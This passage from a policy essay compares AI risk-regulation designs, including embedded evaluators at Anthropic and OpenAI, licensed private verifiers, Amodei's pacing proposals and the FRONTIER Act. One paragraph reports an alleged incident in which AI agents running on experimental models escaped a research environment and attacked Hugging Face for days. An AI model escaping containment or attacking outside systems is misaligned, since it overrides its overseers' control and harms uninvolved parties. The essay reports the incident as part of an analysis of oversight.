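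One weakness of dividing lasting standards from frequent checks is that people can disagree about whether a model has crossed an agreed line. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considered whether its models could automate AI research, which might make AI progress too fast to control. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

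If citizens had set that threshold, someone would still have had to use a great deal of judgement to decide whether the models had reached it. Citizens could settle part of this in advance by deciding who gets the benefit of the doubt. For instance, they might require a developer to act as though its model had crossed the threshold unless an outside evaluator was satisfied that it had not.

Some changes also make an old standard useless. People who set a limit on biased rankings in 2021 would not have considered chatbots that interview applicants. A regime that consults the public every few years therefore needs a way to reopen a standard early, and someone other than the company must be able to use it.

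### Depending on the company for information

The FDA relies almost entirely on trials that drug companies run or pay for, but it still sends back applications that don't satisfy it. A company that withholds data keeps its own drug off the market. If an agency has to prove that a product is dangerous before it can act, the company gains by giving it as little information as possible. Relying on companies for information therefore threatens an agency's independence less under a true licence than under a power to block releases.

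Dependence on people is harder to remove. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University finance professor, to study how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim reported that staff were reluctant to challenge the banks, and some interviewees said examiners were captured soon after they arrived. These examiners worked for a public authority with considerable legal power, but neither that power nor their access to the banks was enough to keep them independent.

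This history matters because AI companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started work on this basis. Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have Anthropic equipment and desks, and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do.

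In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, but embedded assessors can examine how the company works as well as what its models do.

| Feature | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors | Aim it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
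| Who chooses the evaluator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Private risk management |
| What the evaluator sees | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | What falls within an agreed scope | Private risk management, and the monitoring that a licence needs |
| What the evaluator may publish | Its findings, with no company veto | Its findings, though OpenAI can ask for a delay | Accountability |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, within preset categories that it interprets | OpenAI, for confidential information | Private risk management |
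| Power to stop a release | None | None | – |

Neither arrangement gives the public a say beforehand, and licensing would require the power missing from the last row. The closest match is private risk management with some accountability added.

METR's first assessment under the new terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how the features interact. The evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential material that might help rivals develop AI faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

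METR's formal terms were worse in the earlier review. The agreement for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had relied solely on the company's internal risk report, whereas the later team saw much more. An evaluator with better access learns more secrets, so the company has more to remove. Greater access improved METR's knowledge much more than the public's.

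Readers therefore have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see. A wider group of experts would be most useful when the evidence is unclear, and METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Anthropic has a fair reason for secrecy, since helping rivals move faster could be dangerous. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and nobody outside the company decides which reason applies.

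There is some evidence that evaluators can criticise a company that gives them access. In May, before the embedded arrangement, METR (2026) said publicly that an Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR also published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold.

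These disagreements had little effect on Anthropic, because METR did not conclude that the company should withhold a model. Telling it to delay a product worth billions of dollars would be a much harder test. METR has less power than the bank examiners but more freedom to speak. Examiners' findings are generally confidential by law, so the public may not notice if examiners become too friendly with a bank. METR's readers can at least judge its published reasoning over time.

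Evaluators can also depend financially on the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic is nevertheless paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR says that AI companies have given it access to their models and tokens to run them. This help may be worth little compared with Accenture's contract, but METR could not do much of its work without it.

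Access and independence also don't guarantee good tests. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require a copy of the model. Embedded evaluators could eventually give a licensing agency expertise it lacks, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to include them. But if the companies chose and paid the evaluators, an agency that relied on them would still depend indirectly on the companies.

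### Conflicts of principle, design and cost

The candour problem is mostly a design problem. The aviation scheme protects people who report mistakes but still publishes the mistakes, and a law can require tests that companies would rather avoid. Anthropic's control over redactions is also a design problem. An independent official could see the disputed evidence and decide whether removing it protected the public or only the company.

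The main problem with repeated public deliberation is its cost. Consulting the public about standards and then reporting results against those standards costs far less than consulting the public about every version, though some questions will have to be reopened because the technology changes quickly. Independent expertise is also expensive.

Two conflicts of principle would remain even with a well-drafted law and plenty of money. The first arises because some evidence is too dangerous to make public. If a tester finds a working method for getting a model to design a pathogen, the public can't safely inspect it and has to rely on someone who has inspected it. The second is over who makes the final decision on how much risk other people must bear. A company can propose a limit and an agency can refine it, but if the company accepts a risk that the public has rejected, one of them has to give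 way.

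## Ways of combining the aims in one regime

Several proposals combine the aims of risk regulation by dividing evidence and decisions among different people. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would make only part of each company's assessment public. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose that licensed private firms do much of the regulating. Dario Amodei would subject frontier developers to several kinds of checks. Two proposals in Congress would divide responsibility between the federal government and the states.

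### Publishing part of the evidence

Senator Ron Wyden and other Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. The bill covers software that helps make critical decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. It applies mainly to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue.

An employer that wanted to use a hiring tool would have to study the tool's effects before and while using it, and send a summary every year to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The FTC would publish an annual report on trends across the summaries. It would also keep a searchable public repository where a job applicant could look up which decisions the employer had automated, where the data came from, some general performance figures and how to contest a decision.

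Keeping the full study inside the company protects candour, but the company would also write the summary and could leave things out. If the study reported an impact ratio of 0.67 for the tool and the engineers' suspicion that the old résumés caused it, the summary might include only the ratio. The FTC could use its investigative powers to demand the whole study, but it would first need some reason to ask.

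The annual report could be more useful than any single entry in the repository. Suppose 200 employers use the same vendor's tool, and the tool wrongly rejects five disabled applicants a year at each. An employer looking at its own five cases might attribute them to chance. The FTC would have 200 summaries about the same product, with 1,000 wrongful rejections in total. Risk tiers are bad at finding small harms with a common cause, and combining the summaries is a fairly cheap way to find them, provided that companies measure errors in the same way.

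The bill leaves the acceptable level of error mostly to the company. The employer would have to try to remove or reduce serious harms it found, but the bill sets no minimum impact ratio. The FTC or a state attorney general could sue a company that skipped its assessment. A rejected applicant could not sue under the bill, but she would know where to send a complaint.

### Licensed private regulators

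*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes to address two weaknesses in existing regulation by separating the choice of goals from the choice of methods. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while the private standards bodies that have this knowledge do not answer to voters. Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then also affiliated with OpenAI, and Clark works at Anthropic.

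The government would set an outcome that companies must achieve. The outcome could be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a ban on hiring practices with an unjustifiable effect on protected groups. Private firms would then apply for licences to regulate by showing that their methods achieve the outcome. Every company in the market would have to hire one of the licensed firms, which would write detailed requirements, monitor its clients and penalise violations. The government would supervise the private regulators and could take away their licences.

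Since the private regulators would compete for clients, each would have reason to develop cheaper and less disruptive tests. One might build software that samples a hiring tool's decisions every night, which a government department would probably not do. Hadfield and Clark also expect successful firms to work in many countries, with a licence from each country's government. A small country could then draw on expertise that it could not afford to employ.

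A system of private regulators depends on whether the government can tell a good regulator from a lax one. This is feasible for hiring tools. Suppose the government requires that tools reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants, and one regulator lets its clients reject 4%. If the government sent 1,000 test applications from candidates it knows to be qualified, it would expect about 20 rejections from tools that just met the standard and about 40 from the lax regulator's clients. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large.

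The same method fails for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator holds the yearly chance of a catastrophe among its clients to 0.1%, while a lax one lets it rise to 1%. The chance that the lax regulator's clients get through ten years without a catastrophe is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

compared with about 0.99 for the strict regulator's clients. Ten quiet years would be nearly as likely under either, so the government would have learned almost nothing about which regulator was better. It would have to judge them in some other way, for instance by giving both the same deliberately flawed model and comparing what they found.

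The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on frontier models, contains a modified version of this scheme. It would require the largest developers to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would see unredacted records, assess whether the developer's precautions were adequate, and report to the department and the developer at least every six months. It could recommend changes but, unlike Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, could not impose fines. The bill would penalise a developer for withholding records or failing to answer a report. It has no direct penalty for rejecting the recommendations, though the department's rules might add one.

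### Shopping for leniency

One objection is that companies will hire whichever regulator asks least of them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many top-rated securities later collapsed. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that corporate bond ratings became more generous and less accurate as a third large agency took business from the other two. Competition had this effect because the customers paying for ratings wanted high ones rather than accurate ones.

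A licence gives the private regulator something to lose, but the threat has to be large enough. Suppose leniency would win a verifier new clients and bring in an extra $15 million a year, and that its licence is worth $200 million. Leniency pays unless the yearly chance of losing the licence for it is at least

15 ÷ 200 = 7.5%

If nothing short of a catastrophe would expose the verifier, and the chance of one is 1% a year, the expected loss is just $2 million a year. The government therefore has to check the verifiers' work itself. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. It would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the fault and the developer had ignored it. That exception gives verifiers a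 good reason to report faults in writing.

Supporters of the bill think these incentives are enough. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but for catastrophic risks the outcomes arrive too late to be the main test. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) argues that no developer will want a verifier that charges more or has a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a thorough verifier may well be slower and more expensive than a careless one. In FAI's argument, the incentive for rigour comes from the threat of losing a licence, and the strength of that threat depends on how willing the department is to check.

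The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, few small firms would take on the work, because one mistake could make them liable for a pandemic. But it also removes the threat of being sued for ordinary carelessness, which would have discouraged verifiers from being lenient.

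An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and could choose which ones. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that the auditors reported 7% of factories as breaking the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

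The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry but lets developers choose among them. Random assignment would be easy to add. It would reduce the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, because a verifier with a clever new method could not use it to win clients, but the government could still reward good methods by giving more assignments to the verifiers that use them. The repeated measurements would be harder to adopt, because a pollution reading takes an afternoon and a serious evaluation of a frontier model can take weeks.

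### Amodei's layers

Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation in November 2026. His June proposal had focused on testing models before release. The new outline also covers what developers do with models internally.

Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company's safeguards worked as described. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei would make all this compulsory because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats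 eye oversight*).

The remaining principles concern speed. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. If each model makes the next one arrive sooner, people may lose the ability to check what is happening. Amodei would impose a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could lengthen the wait. He would also have legislation moderate how fast capabilities improve across the industry.

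Several layers of checking can catch more than one. If three checks each miss 30% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

But if all three rely on the same test results from the developer, they may miss the same models, and the share could stay close to 30%. Embedded evaluators help because they can look for evidence missing from the company's assessment. More checks also cause more false alarms. If each check independently flags 10% of safe models by mistake, and a single flag blocks a release, the three together would block about 27% of safe models. A law with this many layers needs a rule for what happens when they disagree. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process but has not yet specified one.

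Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow parts of the outline. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. The company also postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. These steps slow its development of new models, but it can reverse them at any time.

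### Capture, or too little

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day as Amodei. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. In September, Sacks had told CBS News that fears of AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

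Sacks has a point about who gains. Anthropic already admits embedded evaluators and has begun to observe a waiting period, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a rival that does neither. An industry-wide limit on pace would also tend to preserve the lead of whichever companies were ahead when it began.

Other parts of the plan fit the accusation of regulatory capture poorly. A company that had captured its regulator would normally want protection from lawsuits and from stricter state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei rejecting both. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every regulation, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas. The government could also use its blocking power against Anthropic, as it did in June.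 The charge of capture is a good reason to keep companies from writing the tests and choosing the testers, but not to give up testing, because leaving safety to the developers would give them even more control than a captured agency would.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, criticises Amodei from the opposite direction. Amodei argues that by leading the field and behaving responsibly, Anthropic draws its rivals into a "Race to the Top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that a company that races towards superintelligence encourages others to do the same, and that Anthropic's standard of safety is still "woefully inadequate". He also complains that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. But he agrees with Amodei about liability and about leaving states free to act.

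If Mowshowitz is right about the size of the risk, the important question is how long the speed limit would delay superintelligence. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and a 14-day wait by about five weeks. The delay is short because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a new model lets them work 10% faster, work that would take 300 days with it takes 330 with the old one, so going without the new model for the whole period would set them back only 30 days.

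Writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) reached similar figures in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Postponing one training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland's figures and the earlier ones both come from the project's own model, so their agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Still, the reason the delays are short does not depend on the model's details. Amodei has written that slowing down by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably not produce that long a slowdown on its own.

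Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure for using it can avoid contested judgements, because the science of measuring these risks is too young. He would rather pause AI research soon and seek an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, since authoritarian governments might then build the technology first. He would use export controls and better security to preserve the American lead while developers slowed down.

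### Two federal bills

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risks, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. These duties resemble those in California's SB 53. In return, for three years states could not regulate the development of AI models, but could still regulate how people use them. Obernolte said they were publishing the draft to get comments before introducing a bill.

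The FRONTIER Act grew out of this draft. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. Stanton quotes one professor of public policy who expects them to be much more active in regulating AI, and another who thinks President Trump would veto whatever they passed.

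The bill's duties depend on a developer's size as well as the computation it uses. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents within 72 hours. The larger companies that need an annual audit must also publish and follow a safety framework. Only those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years need a licensed verifier. The theft of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which closes a gap in California's law. But the Commerce Department may raise the computation threshold and not lower it, so the bill offers no way to include dangerous models that need less computation.

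The verifiers would judge developers by a cost-benefit test. A developer's precautions are adequate if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. Take a model with expected benefits of $500 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

0.01 × $10,000 billion = $100 billion

so the model passes easily. It would still pass if the developer had refused to spend $20 million on a safeguard that would halve the danger, since the bill compares the model's total benefits with its total risk. A stricter test would ask whether each further precaution was worth its cost. The bill's test also adds the developer's profits and its customers' gains together and sets them against losses that may fall on people who got nothing from the model.

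The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, though the secretary could renew a final order with new findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the department would have to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. No federal official could use any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

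This is a clear improvement on the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June, but it has two gaps. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might have to wait several weeks to learn the reasons for a suspension, although Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days. Officials could also try to avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as keeping technology from foreign armies.

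### What pre-emption does to accountability

Pre-emption, the displacement of state laws by a national one, is the most disputed part of both proposals. The June draft would have blocked a wide range of state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act would block fewer laws, but with no end date. States could not impose new requirements on developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits of how they handle those risks, or incident reports. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children, decide what software their own agencies buy, and enforce general laws such as those on consumer protection.

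The FRONTIER Act would change very little for a hiring tool, because it concerns only catastrophes. New York City could still require employers to publish bias audits. The June draft might have made more difference, because a state law on how vendors train hiring software could have counted as regulating development, although a law on how employers use it would not.

The change would be large for frontier models. Rep. Trahan's office says the pre-emption clause is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But the bill bars only "new substantive obligations", and a court might decide that a law already in force is not new. If those laws are pre-empted, developers could have no duty at all for a time, because the clause has no delayed starting date and they would get at least a year to publish their federal frameworks.

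One argument for a single national law is democratic. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so a strict rule in California affects customers in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Catastrophes can also cross state borders, and companies can comply more cheaply with one set of rules than with fifty.

Opponents of pre-emption argue that it leaves fewer governments able to act when one of them does nothing. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Amodei also wants a federal floor, and Mowshowitz would accept "only the narrowest of preemption windows". Recent history supports them. Congress had passed no law on frontier safety when California acted, and the annual audit in the FRONTIER Act resembles the one that Illinois adopted.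 If an earlier Congress had barred states from legislating, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have had no state laws to copy.

The bill does leave states some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers for up to $1 million for each day of a violation. This could be much tougher than California's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that saved $5 million by skipping a promised safeguard could owe more than that after six days.

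But the federal government could take control of such a case. If California sued a developer for skipping a promised test and the US attorney general then sued over the same violation, the court would have to pause California's case. It would resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. If the federal case came first, California could not sue over that violation while that case was pending. A federal administration friendly to a developer might therefore sue and settle for a small penalty, and the state might have no way to pursue its own case.

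States would also lose the ability to decide what developers owe the public. Californians who wanted stricter audits would have to persuade Congress instead of their state legislature. The outside oversight Governor Newsom proposed in November would probably conflict with the bill wherever it concerned catastrophic risks. His emergency shutdown power might survive, because it does not clearly fall under any of the three subjects the bill reserves for the federal government.

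### Where the public is missing

The table compares the Algorithmic Accountability Act, Hadfield and Clark's scheme, Amodei's outline and the FRONTIER Act.

| | Algorithmic Accountability Act | Regulatory markets | Amodei's outline | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets acceptable risk | Mostly the company | The government, by setting outcomes | The government, when it decides whether to block a model | Congress sets a general test, which verifiers apply |
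| Who sees the evidence | The company sees everything, the FTC a summary, the public extracts | The private regulator, with enough going to the government to judge its work | Evaluators and regulators, with serious incidents made public | The verifier sees everything, federal officials can ask to, the public gets redacted reports |
| When the check happens | Before use and regularly afterwards | As often as the private regulator requires | At the start of training and internal use, and before release | At least every six months for the largest developers, yearly for other large ones |
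| What follows from failure | A lawsuit by the FTC or a state | A penalty for the company, or loss of licence for a lax regulator | A block on training, internal use or release | Fines, loss of the verifier's licence, or an emergency order |
| Public's say beforehand | Comments on the FTC's rules, and consultation by companies | Through elected governments | None in the five principles | Comments on the Commerce Department's rules |

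All of these proposals let someone outside the company see the evidence, but they give the public little influence over what risk is acceptable. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require a company to consult outsiders, such as advocates for affected groups, "to the extent possible". The company could choose whom to ask and would not have to follow their advice.

Hadfield and Clark rely on elected governments to express the public's wishes. This works when the government states the required outcome as a number. But if it only forbids hiring practices with an "unjustifiable" effect on women, the private regulator, whose clients are the employers, has to decide what is justifiable.

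The FRONTIER Act would give the public a better opportunity, because the Commerce Department would have to invite comments on its rules for safety frameworks and verifiers, and to review the framework rules every year. But each verifier would propose its own benchmarks in its licence application, and these might determine how much help with a cyberattack is too much. Expert panels could advise the department on the application, but the bill does not require the department to consult anyone else. Members of the public could also report dangerous incidents to the department, but it would only have to read the reports from developers.

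In Amodei's outline, the speed limit is the decision that most needs public input, because setting it requires a value judgement. A longer wait might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a medicine that someone needs.

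## Whether AI risk regulation should pursue all three aims

The four combined designs show that one law can serve several aims. A legislature could instead choose one aim, pursue it properly and leave the rest to other laws.

### The case for combining the aims

The argument for combining them has three premises:

- Each aim corrects a failure that the others leave. Companies that manage their own risks ignore costs to outsiders, a licensing agency needs a standard that people accept as legitimate, and the public needs information from experts.
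- No single aim covers every harm that AI can do.
- The costs of combining the aims are bearable.

Recent evidence supports the claim about outside costs. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a research environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves safeguards out of its model experiments and that it missed signs of earlier escapes. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. No court has tested the allegations, but if they are right, OpenAI saved the cost of closer monitoring while Hugging Face bore the harm. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's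 Office, 2026), which announced the suit, says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

AI companies concede part of this. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute. Anthropic also warned investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If neither the developer nor its insurers can pay for a loss, the victims bear it, and the developer has too little reason to take precautions, as in the earlier cost-sharing example.

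It is less clear that licensing needs public input to be legitimate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei was proposing a slower pace while his company, Anthropic, was winning the race. An agency that adopted Anthropic's preferred standard would have the same problem. But Congress gave the FDA its standard for drugs, and voters can replace its members. The public has a stronger claim to a further say where a statute leaves a value judgement open, as the GDPR does with "fairness".

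The public needs expert information, but a duty to let outside evaluators test a system and publish their findings could provide it without a licence. The need for this information therefore does not by itself show that licensing is necessary. Each aim needs something from the others, but may not need any of them in full.

The harms of AI do vary, but this supports having several laws at least as much as it supports having one law with several aims. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, lists ten kinds of harm, from faulty computer code and biased bail decisions to pollution, disinformation and pandemics. A tax on energy might reduce the pollution but would do nothing about the bail decisions. At least eight American agencies already regulate AI in their own fields, and some dangers may call for rules that don't mention AI. Making a biological weapon,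 for example, requires materials as well as instructions, so stricter checks on the laboratories that supply synthetic DNA might prevent more attacks than restrictions on chatbots.

Whether the costs are bearable depends on how much harm is left for each extra layer of regulation to prevent. Imagine that company testing, an agency's review and a public process each prevent half of the harm that remains, and that each costs $200,000 a year. For a system with an expected harm of $1 million a year, they save

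$500,000, then $250,000, then $125,000

so the last one costs more than it saves. In general, a third layer is worthwhile only if

expected harm ÷ 8 > $200,000

which means an expected harm above $1.6 million a year. A frontier model would pass easily, but a small vendor's hiring tool might not. The calculation undervalues public input, since people may want a say even when it prevents no further harm. It also leaves out the shortage of experts. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of people with new AI doctorates went into government in 2022, so three programmes that each needed specialists might compete for the same few people.

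### The case for choosing one aim

A law with several aims is hard to judge. Suppose a law on hiring tools cuts wrongful rejections by 5%, delays new tools by two months and attracts 3,000 public comments. Its supporters can cite the drop in rejections or the comments, and its opponents can cite the delay, but nobody can say whether it succeeded without deciding how much each result matters. A law with a single aim can be judged by one result. For example, New York's Local Law 144 was supposed to inform job applicants, and a survey of employers' websites was enough to show that it mostly didn't.

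A legislature can reduce this problem by naming a measure for each aim and saying which aim comes first. For example, people judge hospitals by both death rates and waiting times, and a hospital can do well on one and badly on the other. But legislators often prefer vague purposes because they can attract votes from people who would disagree about precise ones.

Work by Guha and colleagues supports the complaint that pursuing several aims hides trade-offs. They distinguish two ways AI regulation can go wrong. *Regulatory mismatch* occurs when a rule does not address the harm that prompted it, or when obeying the rule causes some other harm. *Value conflict* occurs when pursuing one goal makes another harder to achieve.

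Their example of mismatch is the rule of thumb that a hiring tool's impact ratio should be at least 0.8. A vendor can raise the ratio by deleting information that correlates with sex or race. If that information was also the best predictor of job performance, the tool becomes less accurate and may be no fairer. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a shorter policy brief, adds that software strictly enforcing the ratio may resemble a quota, which American discrimination law disfavours.

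A law can contain a trade-off that nobody has acknowledged, such as the one between privacy and fairness. An agency can't check whether a program treats racial groups differently without knowing people's race, but privacy law requires it to collect as little personal data as possible. When a presidential order required US agencies to assess racial disparities in their programs, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered the work.

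Guha and colleagues warn that if Congress enacts only general principles, companies and officials will have to resolve such conflicts. They want legislators to face the conflicts and, where possible, agree on priorities. They admit that Congress may then fail to agree and pass nothing, as has happened with privacy legislation. Their warning counts against vague laws more than against laws with several aims, because a law concerned only with fairness would still reduce privacy and might do so without mentioning it.

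Pursuing all three aims could plausibly increase compliance work without making anyone safer. A vendor might have to describe the same test in a public notice, a licence application and an internal risk register, and pay three people to keep the descriptions consistent. Guha and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps when standards are flexible and the company pays the auditor. But choosing a single aim would not prevent useless paperwork, because companies can also produce it for a law with only one purpose. A legislature could save more work by letting companies use one set of test results to meet several requirements.

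### One instrument for each goal

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen made a more exact argument in the 1950s, that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets. He was writing about economic policy, where the targets might be low inflation and full employment.

The earlier example of the vendor that tests less thoroughly when it has to publish illustrates the rule. The vendor finds 20 problems if it publishes nothing and 12 if it publishes everything. Let d be the share it must publish, and assume that the number it finds falls steadily as d rises:

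problems found = 20 − 8d

problems the public learns of = d × (20 − 8d)

Now suppose the legislature wants the vendor to find 20 problems and the public to learn of 10. If publication is its only instrument, it can't achieve both. The vendor finds 20 only when d is zero, and then the public learns of none. For the public to learn of 10, d must be about 0.69, and the vendor then finds only 14.5.

Compulsory tests provide another instrument. If they uncover four problems that the vendor would otherwise have avoided finding, the legislature can set d at 0.5:

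problems found = 20 − (8 × 0.5) + 4 = 20

problems the public learns of = 0.5 × 20 = 10

Under Tinbergen's rule, a government needs at least as many independent policy instruments as it has targets. A law can therefore pursue several aims if it has enough instruments. But the rule is a reason not to expect one impact assessment to inform the public, persuade a regulator and help engineers find faults, since a version that suits one of these readers may be bad for the others.

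The rule has limits that matter for AI. Guha and colleagues point out that the usual categories of instrument blur, so counting instruments by name can mislead. A register becomes a form of disclosure if the agency publishes it, and an audit becomes a licence if the government must review it before an AI system is released. Two duties with different names might affect a company in the same way, and would then count as only one instrument. One instrument may also be enough for two goals if they rise and fall together.

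Adding instruments can't help when the goals are logically incompatible. In the earlier hiring example, no tool could both select men and women at equal rates and make no errors according to the employer's records.

### A hiring tool, a patient chatbot and a frontier model

A law can have one leading aim and still use tools suited to the other two. This addresses much of the argument for choosing only one aim, because people can judge the law mainly by its leading aim. Which aim should lead depends on the system.

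For hiring tools, regulation should aim for democratic oversight, because the main dispute is over how errors should be distributed between groups, and an employer can withdraw a bad tool. The public could help set the standard every few years, independent auditors could apply it, and vendors could test their own tools each month. Because of the mismatch that Guha and colleagues describe, the standard should cover wrongful rejections in each group as well as the impact ratio. Licensing every tool would probably cost more than it was worth.

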